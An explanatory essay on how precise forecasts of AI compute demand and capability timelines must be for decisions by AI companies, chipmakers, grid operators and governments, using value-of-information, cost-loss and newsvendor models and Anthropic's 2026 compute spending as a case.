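# How precise forecasts of compute demand and AI capability timelines need to be for decisions

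## What is being forecast, and who acts on the forecasts?

AI companies train and run their systems on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can draw as much power as a city. Chips, buildings and power plants take years to make, so the people who pay for them, and the officials who write rules about them, have to act on forecasts. They mostly want to know how much computing AI companies will buy, how many chips manufacturers will be able to supply, and when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability. The answers depend on one another. For example, a system that could do most office work would sell well, and its owner would need far more computing to serve the customers, so a forecast of demand usually relies on a forecast of ability.

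### Compute and its units

"Compute" means the computing resources that train and run AI systems. People measure it in four ways, depending on what they have to decide.

The smallest unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training of a recent leading model, the process in which it learns patterns from data, at about 10^26 FLOP, which would take everyone on Earth some 400 million years at one calculation a second each. Compute can also be measured in chips, but a raw count is misleading because newer chips do more work than older ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, therefore counts in H100-equivalents, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines one as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100. Grid engineers use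 gigawatts (GW), each enough to serve around a million American homes, and finance departments use dollars. In February 2026 Amazon planned capital spending of $200 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s would be about the size of the largest in mid-2024. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone need 70 megawatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to include the other equipment in the servers, which gives 127 megawatts, and then by a factor for cooling and other losses in the building. If that factor is 1.14, the site needs about 145 megawatts, enough for roughly 145,000 homes. At Epoch's typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, it would cost about $5.6 billion. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15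 operations a second in the arithmetic common in training. If the chips sustain 40 per cent of that (an assumption for this example), the site completes a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 29 days.

Every multiplier in that chain is an estimate, and the choice of what to include can matter more than the estimate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a power need of over 10 GW for the world's AI chips. Epoch AI also gives about 30 GW for all the AI chips sold as of 2025. The larger figure includes a 2.5-fold allowance for servers, networking and cooling, and without it the figure is about 12 GW. A reader who compared the two headline figures without the footnotes could mistake this difference in scope for a threefold error.

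Dollars are an even less reliable measure of computing capacity. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, but $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the $500 billion for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, would buy about 11 GW. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects a little over 9 GW for Stargate by 2029, though some of the money may go to capacity that opens later. The conversion rates also change over time. AI hardware becomes roughly 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, according to the same page, so a gigawatt two years from now should do about twice the computing of a gigawatt today.

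### Supply, and why it hides demand

Chip supply is the number of AI chips that manufacturers can deliver. Even the current stock is uncertain. Epoch's count of more than 15 million H100-equivalents is based on company accounts and analysts' estimates. The 13 large American sites that Epoch first tracked with satellite images and permits hold only about 15 per cent of the total.

When chips are scarce, every chip sells, so sales figures measure how many chips the factories could make and give little indication of how many more customers would have bought. Chips were scarce in January 2026, when C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, described the company's output as the bottleneck in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

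Shortages make data-centre growth easier to forecast. If turbines, transformers and chips are all on back order, data centres cannot grow much faster than suppliers can deliver. Capital spending by just five technology companies now exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production, yet the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its central outlook for data-centre electricity demand to 2030 close to the previous year's because of these bottlenecks. The limit lasts only as long as the shortages, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* allows for higher demand after 2030, once investment has relieved them.

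### Timelines, and the three forms of a forecast

A capability timeline is a probability distribution over the dates at which AI systems reach a stated level of ability. Changing the definition of that level can move experts' answers by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses "artificial general intelligence" for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers to speak of a "country of geniuses in a data center". A date forecast for one of these can't be used for the other.

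Forecasters can state any of the three quantities as a point, an interval or a distribution. A point forecast is a single value, such as "2030". It doesn't specify whether 2030 is the most likely year, the year by which the probability reaches 50 per cent, or just a round number. An interval gives a lower and an upper bound, and should come with a probability, as in "80 per cent between 2027 and 2050". A distribution assigns a probability to every date, so readers can work out the chance that the event happens before any deadline they care about.

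Most public statements fall between these forms. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei put the chance of his "country of geniuses" arriving within one to three years at about 50 per cent, and within ten years at 95 per cent or more. These two points on a distribution leave a chance of roughly 45 per cent that it arrives in three to ten years, which a listener who remembers only "one to three years" would miss.

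### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same event. Ana gives 2030. Ben gives 2027 to 2050 and attaches a probability of 80 per cent.

Ana's forecast is more precise because precision is only the narrowness of the stated range, and hers is narrower. Her forecast is precise before anything has happened, even if she guessed the range.

Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to what happens. If the event arrives in 2031, Ana's forecast is off by one year and the middle of Ben's range by seven or eight. If it arrives in 2045, Ana's forecast is off by fifteen years and the middle of Ben's range by six or seven. Ben's range contains the date in both cases, but a range that wide is likely to.

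Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. It can only be judged over many forecasts, so the single event above cannot show whether Ben is well calibrated. If he gives a hundred such ranges at 80 per cent and about eighty contain the outcome, he is. If only fifty do, he is overconfident and his ranges should be wider. If ninety-eight do, his ranges could be narrower. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. For example, someone who gives a city's average frequency of rain as the forecast every morning will be well calibrated, but won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

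Forecasts of chip sales or data-centre power can be checked every year, so forecasters build up a track record. Advanced AI, on any one definition, arrives only once, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts to calibrate against among the field's main weaknesses. A forecaster who gives a narrow range for the arrival date therefore has little evidence of accuracy that an outsider can check.

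### Who decides, and how far ahead

A decision's lead time is the interval between committing to something and its taking effect. It determines how far ahead the forecast has to reach.

AI companies have some of the shortest lead times. Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. The sites that Epoch tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt. Smaller projects can go faster. Ostrovsky reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days. These companies need a forecast of their own sales.

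A chipmaker has to look further ahead. Wei told investors in January that a new factory takes two to three years to build. He said the $52–56 billion TSMC then planned to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's supply and only a little to 2027's, so the spending was for 2028 and 2029. Raising output after construction takes another one to two years, according to remarks quoted by SemiWiki, a trade site. If the chips also need a new manufacturing technology, going from development to volume production takes five to seven years, as TSMC (2026) told investors in July. On that schedule, a technology that enters development in 2026 would reach volume production between 2031 and 2033.

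Grid operators decide which power plants may connect and which lines to build. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up 2025 Edition* (2025) reports that a typical American project that began operating in 2024 had waited 55 months after requesting a connection, compared with 36 months for one built in 2015 and 22 for one built in 2008. For projects built in 2025, Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* puts the median above five years in the regions with data. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA. The wait for equipment is two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter account of the agency's work by currentclimatedp. Since a data centre can be built in two years, a grid operator who approves a plant today is often providing for data centres that nobody has announced yet. The large cloud companies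 seem to have anticipated this, as they told Wei that they had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier.

The United States introduced its first broad export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. A government that wants to limit another country's access to AI chips needs time to draft a rule, consult on it and bring it into force. Even then, the rule takes time to have much effect, because chips already delivered keep working. Officials therefore need to forecast how many chips the other country would have without the rule, and how much those chips will matter by the time the rule has an effect.

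Funders such as public science agencies and charitable foundations choose among projects with different lead times. A grant to test existing AI models can yield results within a year. A doctoral programme produces its first independent researchers after four or five years, and a new institute may take longer to have an effect. A timeline forecast can help funders judge which projects will finish soon enough to be useful.

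### How growth errors compound

Lead time matters so much because AI's growth compounds, so forecasts that assume different growth rates move further apart each year. Amodei puts Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growth of tenfold a year. If that growth continues, the run rate reaches $100 billion after one year and $1 trillion after two. If growth is fivefold, it reaches $50 billion and then $250 billion. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2 after one year and 4 after two. The company has to choose how much compute to reserve before it knows which is right.

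If one forecaster expects growth by a factor of *a* each year and another expects a factor of *b*, their forecasts differ by a factor of (*a*/*b*)^*n* after *n* years. The table gives this gap for three disagreements.

| Yearly growth, high against low | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x against 5x | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 3x against 2x | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
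| 59% against 55% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.14 |

The figure in the last column of the top row only illustrates the arithmetic. Growing tenfold each year for five years would take $10 billion to a quadrillion dollars, several times the annual output of the world economy. Growth that fast has to slow, so forecasters also have to predict when it will.

The middle row is closer to what grid planners face. According to Ostrovsky, data-centre power needs roughly double each year. Amodei told Patel that the capacity the industry builds goes up about threefold a year. These are slightly different measures, but suppose two planners each apply one of these rates to the same quantity. Over the 22 months that a power project took in 2008, their forecasts would come to differ by a factor of about 2. Over the 55 months one took in 2024, they would differ by a factor of more than 6. The longer queue would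 make the gap between their forecasts about three times as large, even though their growth rates hadn't changed.

The bottom row shows when growth errors stay small. In January TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI chips would grow at a rate in the mid-to-high fifties per cent a year from 2024 to 2029. Reading that as 55 to 59 per cent, the two ends are only 14 per cent apart after five years. (Whether the true rate lies between them is another matter. By July Wei would say only that growth looked stronger than before, and declined to give a number.)

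If a quantity grows by a factor of *g* each year, a forecast that gets the date wrong by *d* years gets the amount wrong by a factor of *g*^*d*. When demand doubles every year, a one-year error means building twice the capacity needed, or half of it. When demand grows tenfold every year, a six-month error puts the amount off by a factor of about 3.

The question for the AI company, the chipmaker, the grid operator, the government and the funder is whether narrowing any of these ranges would change what they do. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision makers can accept identical forecasts and still choose differently, because they differ in what they value, what they can do and how much risk they can bear. A single decision maker might also place the same order under two different forecasts.

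## How does a decision determine the precision a forecast needs?

A forecast is precise enough for a decision when a narrower one wouldn't change what the decision maker does, or would change it too little to be worth the effort. That depends on which actions are available and how bad the results of each would be if the forecast turned out wrong. Forecasters often know neither, so they can't tell from their own data how narrow a range their readers need.

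### What information is worth

The mathematics of this problem dates from around 1960. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) developed methods for business problems, including ways to calculate how much a manager should pay to learn an uncertain quantity exactly, and how much to pay for a sample that only improves the estimate. Each amount is a value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

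*Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper by the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard (reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984), argues that Claude Shannon's information theory, developed for communications, doesn't help with decisions because it considers only probabilities. If losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally unlikely, news of either carries the same amount of information by Shannon's measure.

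In Howard's example, a company must bid on a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what its rivals will bid. Its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the company bids *b*, it wins with probability 1 − *b*/2 and earns *b* − 1/2 on average when it wins. Its expected profit is the product of the two, which is highest at a bid of 1.25. Howard then asked what the company should pay a clairvoyant who could reveal either or both numbers before it bid.

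| What the company knows | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither number | 1.25 | 0.281 | – |
| Its own cost | 1 plus half its cost | 0.292 | 0.010 |
| The lowest rival bid | Just under that bid, if it is above 0.5; otherwise none | 0.563 | 0.281 |
| Both | Just under the rival bid, if it is above the company's cost; otherwise none | 0.583 | 0.302 |

The range of the rival bid is only twice as wide as the range of the cost, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much. A company that knows the rival bid can decide whether to win the contract, and can bid the highest price that still wins. A company that knows only its own cost can adjust its price a little but still has to guess whether it will win. Planners who start by narrowing the widest range may therefore work on the wrong number.

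Real research can't provide more information than a clairvoyant, so no study is worth more than the clairvoyant's fee. If the unit in the table is a million dollars, Howard's company should pay cost accountants no more than about $10,000, however good they are. Intelligence agencies also have to decide how much information is worth. In *A Value for Information*, an article the CIA released in 1996, Oldham asked whether an exact count of Soviet long-range missiles was worth more than an exact count of the interceptors that would defend against American missiles, and proposed using war games to find out.

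The value of information is an average, and in a particular case the information can do harm. Suppose the clairvoyant tells the company that its cost will be 0.9. The company raises its bid to 1.45, the lowest rival bid turns out to be 1.3, and it loses a contract that the uninformed bid of 1.25 would have won at a profit of 0.35. It was still right to listen, because over all possible cases the information helps more than it hurts. Philosophers call the general rule of never turning down free information Good's principle, after the statistician I. J. Good. On the received view, which Gregory Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore, the supposed exceptions all involve some hidden downside to learning. For someone buying chips or turbines, the downside is often the time spent waiting while other customers take the places in the queue.

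### Decisions with two options

The simplest model of how a forecast affects a decision is the cost-loss model from meteorology, in which someone can either pay a fixed cost for protection or risk a larger loss. For example, a fruit grower might pay 20 to heat an orchard against a frost that would destroy fruit worth 100.

If the probability of frost is *p*, going without protection costs 100*p* on average, while protection costs 20 whether or not the frost comes. The grower should therefore protect when 100*p* is more than 20, or when *p* is above 0.2. This probability is the decision threshold, the forecast value at which the best action changes. In general, it equals the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. *The Value of Information in War*, an article on the economics of information, gives a similar example in which rain has a 10 per cent chance of ruining a $500 suit.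 The expected loss is $50, so an umbrella is worth buying at any price below that.

Suppose a forecaster tells the grower that the probability of frost is between 0.4 and 0.8. Every value in that range is above 0.2, so the grower heats the orchard, and narrowing the range to between 0.59 and 0.61 would not change the decision. A range of 0.1 to 0.3 is half as wide, but the grower should heat the orchard if the probability is 0.3 and not if it is 0.1, so a narrower forecast might change the decision.

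A mistake costs more the further the true probability is from the threshold. A grower who skips protection when the probability is really 0.22 loses an extra 2 on average, since the expected loss is 22 and protection costs 20. Skipping it at 0.6 costs an extra 40 on average. Getting the choice right when the probability is close to 0.2 therefore takes a very precise forecast, but a mistake there costs little.

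The grower also needs time to light the heaters. *Predictability past predictability present*, a discussion of weather prediction, points out that a forecast's value depends on the ability to take mitigating action as well as on its information. An exact forecast of next year's electricity demand is of little use to a grid operator whose only remedy is a power plant that takes five years to connect.

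### Learning the probability and learning the outcome

If the grower could find out for certain whether frost would come, heating would be necessary only on frosty nights, at an average cost of 20*p*. Without that knowledge the grower takes the cheaper of the two options, which costs min(20, 100*p*). The value of knowing the outcome is the difference:

min(20, 100*p*) − 20*p*

At a probability of 0.05, the grower would not protect, and the expected cost would be 5. Perfect knowledge would reduce that to 1, so it is worth 4. At 0.6, the grower would protect at a cost of 20. Perfect knowledge would reduce the expected cost to 12, so it is worth 8. Perfect knowledge is worth most at the threshold, where its value is 16.

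Research rarely reveals an outcome, though. A study of the chip market might move your estimate of the chance of a shortage from 20 to 30 per cent without settling whether there will be one. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain how to value this kind of evidence. For each probability the study might leave you with, you work out how well you would expect to do by acting on it. The study's value is the average of those results, weighted by how likely each probability is, minus what you expect from acting on your present estimate. Perfect information is the special case in which the revised probability is always 0 or 1.

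A grower puts the chance of frost at 0.2 and can buy a study that will revise it to 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. Without the study, the expected cost is 20 whether or not the grower protects the crop. With the study, the grower leaves the crop unprotected if the estimate falls to 0.1, at an expected cost of 10, and protects it if the estimate rises to 0.3, at a cost of 20. The average is 15, so the study is worth 5, while knowing in advance whether there will be frost would be worth 16. If the study could only move the estimate to 0.19 or 0.21, it would be worth 0.5.

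If the estimate starts at 0.6 and a study will move it to 0.4 or 0.8, the study is worth nothing, because the grower protects and pays 20 at all three estimates. Knowing the actual outcome beforehand would still be worth 8.

Narrowing the range around a probability can therefore be worthless to someone who would pay well to know the outcome. Companies and governments can often learn the outcome only by waiting. By 2030 everyone will know how much computing AI companies needed in 2029, but it will be too late to build for it. A decision maker who can wait without losing much, or build in stages and stop, can use some of what they learn later, but one who has to commit everything now can only use a study to update the estimate.

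### Forecast quality and forecast value

Meteorologists noticed long ago that a better forecast isn't always more useful. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three senses in which a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they publish. A consultant who privately expects 10 GW of new demand but tells a client 15 GW is inconsistent, even if 15 GW turns out to be right. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happens, including both accuracy and calibration. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecasts. Murphy reported that value doesn't rise in proportion to quality, and that it may even fall as quality improves if only one aspect of quality is considered.

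For example, suppose frost has a 15 per cent chance on half of all nights and a 90 per cent chance on the other half. Carla forecasts 25 per cent on the safer nights and 90 per cent on the dangerous ones, while Dev forecasts 15 per cent and 60 per cent. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Carla's score is about 0.114 and Dev's is about 0.154. Lower scores are better, so Carla is the more accurate forecaster.

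A grower who relies on Carla heats the orchard every night, because both of her numbers are above 0.2, and pays 20 a night. A grower who relies on Dev heats it only on the dangerous nights. The safer nights cost him 15 on average, so his overall average is 17.5. Dev is badly wrong about the dangerous nights, but his error doesn't change the grower's decision, whereas Carla's error of only ten percentage points moves her forecast across the threshold.

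The same gap between accuracy and usefulness appears when companies turn sales forecasts into orders. In *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) replayed ordering decisions on public retail data, including Walmart's, to see what each addition to a planning system contributed. One extra control changed only 15 of 681 executed plans. A planner that looked several periods ahead changed more plans and helped in several settings with long lead times, but when capacity was tight it cost 7.6 per cent more than a simpler method. The simulations used made-up cost weights, so they don't show what any company would save, but they are a reason to check whether an improved forecast changes any orders before crediting it with better results.

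### Deciding how much to build

Most decisions about chips and power are about how much to buy, and the standard model for these is the newsvendor model. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are wasted, and each customer who arrives after the papers run out is a lost sale.

Write *Co* for the cost of having one unit too many and *Cu* for the cost of having one too few. For a data-centre planner, the next gigawatt saves *Cu* if demand turns out to be higher than the capacity already planned, and wastes *Co* if it doesn't. It is worth adding as long as the chance that demand is higher, multiplied by *Cu*, exceeds the chance that it isn't, multiplied by *Co*. The two sides balance when the probability that demand falls within the planned capacity is

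*Cu* / (*Cu* + *Co*)

The critical fractile is the percentile of demand to build for. If a shortage costs three times as much as an excess, the fractile is 3/4, so the planner should build for the 75th percentile and accept a one-in-four chance of falling short.

For example, a planner might forecast demand with a median of 10 GW and an 84th percentile of 20 GW. (These numbers, like the cost ratio, are only illustrative.) The forecast is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of demand follows a bell curve, so demand is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. The 84th percentile is one standard deviation above the median on the logarithmic scale, which here is a factor of 2. The 75th percentile is 0.674 standard deviations above the median, so the planner should build 10 × 2^0.674, or about 16 GW.

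If better research lowers the 84th percentile to 14.1 GW and leaves the median at 10 GW, the same formula gives about 12.6 GW. The planner builds 3.3 GW less, even though the best guess of demand is the same. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the difference is nearly $150 billion.

The table gives the expected penalty for mismatch between capacity and demand under several building plans, counting each gigawatt of excess as 1 and each gigawatt of shortage as 3.

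| Capacity built | Expected cost if the 84th percentile is 20 GW | Expected cost if the 84th percentile is 14.1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 15.7 | 6.4 |
| 12.6 GW | 13.8 | 5.2 |
| 16 GW | 13.1 | 6.4 |
| 20 GW | 13.9 | 9.6 |

With the wider forecast, building anything from 12.6 to 20 GW keeps the cost within about 6 per cent of the minimum, so a planner doesn't need to settle whether the 75th percentile is 15 GW or 17. Taking the median of 10 GW as a point forecast and building exactly that costs noticeably more. Xu and colleagues also found that small mistakes often add little cost. A quick test chose the same planning method as their full simulation in only 55 per cent of cases, but in 79.5 per cent its choice cost essentially the same as the best one.

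In the table, expected cost differs more between the two forecasts than between capacity choices. The best plan has an expected cost of about 13.1 under the wider forecast and about 5.2 under the narrower one. Most of the 13.1 comes from not knowing demand, and no choice of capacity can remove that part.

The difference of 7.9 slightly overstates what the planner should pay for the research, because it assumes the research will leave the median at 10 GW. The research could instead move the median to around 7 GW or 15 GW. Averaged over the medians consistent with the original forecast, the expected cost after the research is about 6.2. This is higher than the cost with a median of 10 GW because errors in gigawatts are larger when demand is larger. The research is therefore worth about 6.9, roughly half the 13.1 that a perfect forecast would be worth.

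The cost ratio also determines which part of the forecast needs to be accurate. If shortage and excess cost the same, the planner should build for the median, which is 10 GW under both forecasts, so the width doesn't affect the order. Xu and colleagues weighted a shortage at five times the cost of holding stock, which in the one-period newsvendor model means building for the 83rd percentile. If a shortage is nine times as costly as excess, the target is the 90th percentile, which is 24.3 GW under the wider forecast and 15.6 GW under the narrower one. A company for which shortage is much more costly than excess therefore needs good information about how high demand could go, and can manage with less about the middle of the range.

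The formula doesn't help a buyer who can't get the amount it recommends. Xu and colleagues' simulation caps each order at the available capacity before the order takes effect. If suppliers can deliver only 12 GW, the buyer gets 12 GW whether the forecast is 12.6 or 16.

### What rounding a probability costs

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30 per cent chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) start from this episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and ask how much information analysts lose by using words or broad categories instead of numbers. Many analysts defend the practice by arguing that world politics is too complicated for anyone to tell a 60 per cent chance from a 70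 per cent one.

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 probability forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which mean only "more likely than not". Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. Seven bins correspond to official lists of terms such as "unlikely" and "very likely". The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

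| Forecasters | Seven bins, official 2015 widths | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters were the top 2 per cent of performers each year. Rounding increased their errors by large percentages partly because those errors were so small to begin with. A forecast of 2 per cent for something that doesn't happen adds 0.0004 to the Brier score, and rounding it to 25 per cent makes that 0.0625, over 150 times as much. The median increases were smaller, at 10.2 per cent for seven equal bins and 141.7 per cent for two. Even so, the best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish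 about 11 levels of probability.

Rounding reduced the accuracy of superforecasts most when they were near 0 or 100 per cent. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. Across all forecasters, rounding extreme forecasts had mixed results. The median effect was to make their most confident forecasts slightly more accurate, as one would expect if many of them were too confident. Once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy, the ability to make fine distinctions didn't depend on education or numeracy, but people who had taken an hour's training in probability were better at it.

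These figures measure quality in Murphy's sense, but how rounding affects a decision depends on the threshold. If forecasts are rounded into two bins, the fruit grower will always hear 25 or 75 per cent. Both are above the grower's threshold of 20 per cent, so the grower pays 20 for protection even on a night when the forecaster put the risk at 2 per cent. With three bins, a 30 per cent risk becomes 17 per cent, and the grower leaves the orchard unprotected when it should be heated. But someone whose threshold is exactly 50 per cent loses nothing with two bins, because the boundary between them is also at 50 per cent. A forecaster with a single client could choose bins to suit that client's threshold, but members of the public have many different thresholds, which is a good reason to publish the number itself.

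The study doesn't justify precise statements about AI in the 2030s. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't describe forecasts over several years. Nobody has shown that anyone can distinguish a 30 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2035 from a 35 per cent chance.

### Where the formulas fail

Every calculation so far has treated a loss of 100 as five times as bad as a loss of 20. That is reasonable for an organisation that makes many such decisions and can absorb the bad results. Howard made the same assumption, but wrote in a 1967 follow-up that few decision makers would be content to judge a venture by its average return. The uninformed bid in his example has an expected profit of 0.28, but a five-in-eight chance of making no profit.

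Suppose a firm has 110 in total and regards every halving of its money as equally bad. Buying protection leaves it with 90, and an unprotected loss leaves it with 10. The firm should buy protection whenever the probability of loss is above about 0.08. For a firm with the same attitude and 1,000 in total, the threshold is about 0.19, close to the original 0.2. A forecast of 0.1 to 0.3 is too vague for the richer firm, because it includes that firm's threshold, but it is precise enough for the poorer one, which should buy protection anywhere in that range.

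As the poor firm's funds shrink towards 100, the point at which an unprotected loss would leave it with nothing, its threshold falls to zero. It should then pay for protection however small the risk, and the forecast no longer affects the decision. But firms and governments face several possible disasters and can't pay to prevent them all, so they have to compare risks that are each very unlikely. The tournament gave only mixed evidence that anyone but the superforecasters can make fine distinctions between such small probabilities. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because it would do so much damage. That reason for preparing doesn't determine how much they should spend.

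The formulas also need a probability that the decision-makers accept. The economist Richard Zeckhauser, one of Friedman's co-authors, has written about investors who have to act when the probabilities are unknown. Disagreement about the probability is harmless if all the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Two advisers who put the risk at 0.3 and 0.9 can both tell the fruit grower to light the heaters. If they say 0.05 and 0.5, they disagree about the heaters and about how much to spend on settling the question, since perfect knowledge is worth 4 to one and 10 to the other. Calculating the value of information can't resolve the dispute, because the calculation requires the probability they disagree about. Researchers call this deep uncertainty, and they use methods such as robust decision making to find actions that turn out tolerably well whichever adviser is right.

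Disagreement causes another problem when forecasters compete. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, in a paper on oil leases that Howard and Matheson reprint, observed that the winner of an auction tends to be the company that most overestimated the amount of oil. They imagined six bidders whose estimates are right on average but could be anywhere from zero to twice the lease's true value. If all six bid their estimates, the winner pays 71 per cent too much on average. They recommended bidding well below one's own estimate, and lower still as the number of rivals grows. Something similar could happen when companies compete for scarce chips or grid connections, since the keenest buyers will tend to be those with the highest forecasts of demand.

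Finally, a forecast of a chip shortage may affect whether the shortage happens, whereas a forecast of frost doesn't affect the frost. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of a shortage if manufacturers carry on as they are and a 10 per cent chance if they expand, and that they will expand if the published probability is above 20 per cent. If the forecaster publishes 60 per cent, manufacturers expand and shortages occur only 10 per cent of the time, but if the forecaster publishes 10 per cent, manufacturers don't expand and shortages occur 60 per cent of the time. No published probability will match how often shortages then occur. The forecast of 60 per cent would score badly for accuracy, even though it prevents most of the shortages.

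Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. If customers respond to a warning by hoarding chips, forecasting a 60 per cent chance of shortage might raise the chance to 60 per cent, while forecasting 10 per cent would have led to no hoarding and left the chance at 10 per cent. Both forecasts would be calibrated, so a track record can't show which was better to publish.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by forecasting what will happen under each possible response. In the shortage example, the forecaster could publish a probability of 60 per cent if manufacturers don't expand and 10 per cent if they do, and neither number would become false because people read it. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for AI more generally. They point out that a decision maker who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would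 change that chance. A conditional forecast still has to be right about how people will respond, and only one of its conditions will come about, so nobody can check the other number directly.

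## How closely must companies predict demand before they commit to chips and data centres?

Dario Amodei expects AI to bring in trillions of dollars a year before 2030, yet in February 2026 Anthropic was spending somewhat less on compute than some of its competitors. He defended this in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* by arguing that a company could be right about the technology and still go bankrupt if its revenue came a year late.

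### An order too large to risk

Anthropic's revenue reached about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Early in 2026 the company had to choose how much compute it would have at the end of 2027. By then its yearly revenue would be $1 trillion if it kept growing tenfold a year, but only $250 billion if growth slowed to fivefold. Amodei assumed the company would pay for the compute over five years, so an order sized for tenfold growth would commit it to paying $5 trillion.

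He told Patel that a company that had placed that order would go bankrupt if its revenue were only $800 billion. Revenue would come to $800 billion if it grew 8.9 times a year, or if it grew tenfold a year but ran about five weeks late. Nobody can forecast AI sales two years ahead to within five weeks, so Anthropic couldn't place the order however much it believed in AI.

Smaller orders tolerate larger errors. The table compares revenue with the compute bill alone, leaving out salaries, savings and loans.

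| Yearly compute bill at the end of 2027 | Lowest yearly growth that covers it | Longest delay it survives if growth is tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10 times | None |
| $300 billion | 5.5 times | 6 months |
| $100 billion | 3.2 times | 12 months |

The critical fractile doesn't account for bankruptcy, because it is calculated as if the last unneeded chip costs no more than the first. Amodei's simplified accounts help show how much this matters. The company in them pays $100 billion a year for compute, using half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research. At that ratio of compute to revenue, a company needs about $667 billion of compute for $1 trillion of revenue and about $167 billion for $250 billion.

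The larger of those two orders costs $500 billion more, and that money is wasted if demand turns out low. If demand turns out high, a company with the smaller order misses $750 billion of revenue, or $250 billion of profit, and probably loses customers to competitors too. If the total cost of that shortage is $1 trillion, which is only a guess, a shortage is twice as costly as an excess. A company that has to choose between the two orders should then place the larger one if the chance of high demand is above one in three.

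But the larger order also puts the company at risk. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculates that Anthropic's planned share sale would value it at $916 billion to $1.02 trillion. If low demand would both waste the $500 billion and destroy a company worth $1 trillion, the larger order makes sense only when the chance of high demand is above 60 per cent.

A company can order an amount between what the low and high cases would call for, and Amodei settled on one that would support revenue in the hundreds of billions. To choose that amount, a company mostly needs to know how bad the low case could be. If the low case already limits the order, learning that the high case was $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion wouldn't change it.

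A better forecast of AI's abilities wouldn't have helped much either, because Amodei was already fairly confident about when the technology would arrive. He was less sure how quickly customers would start paying for it, and thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later or, less likely, five.

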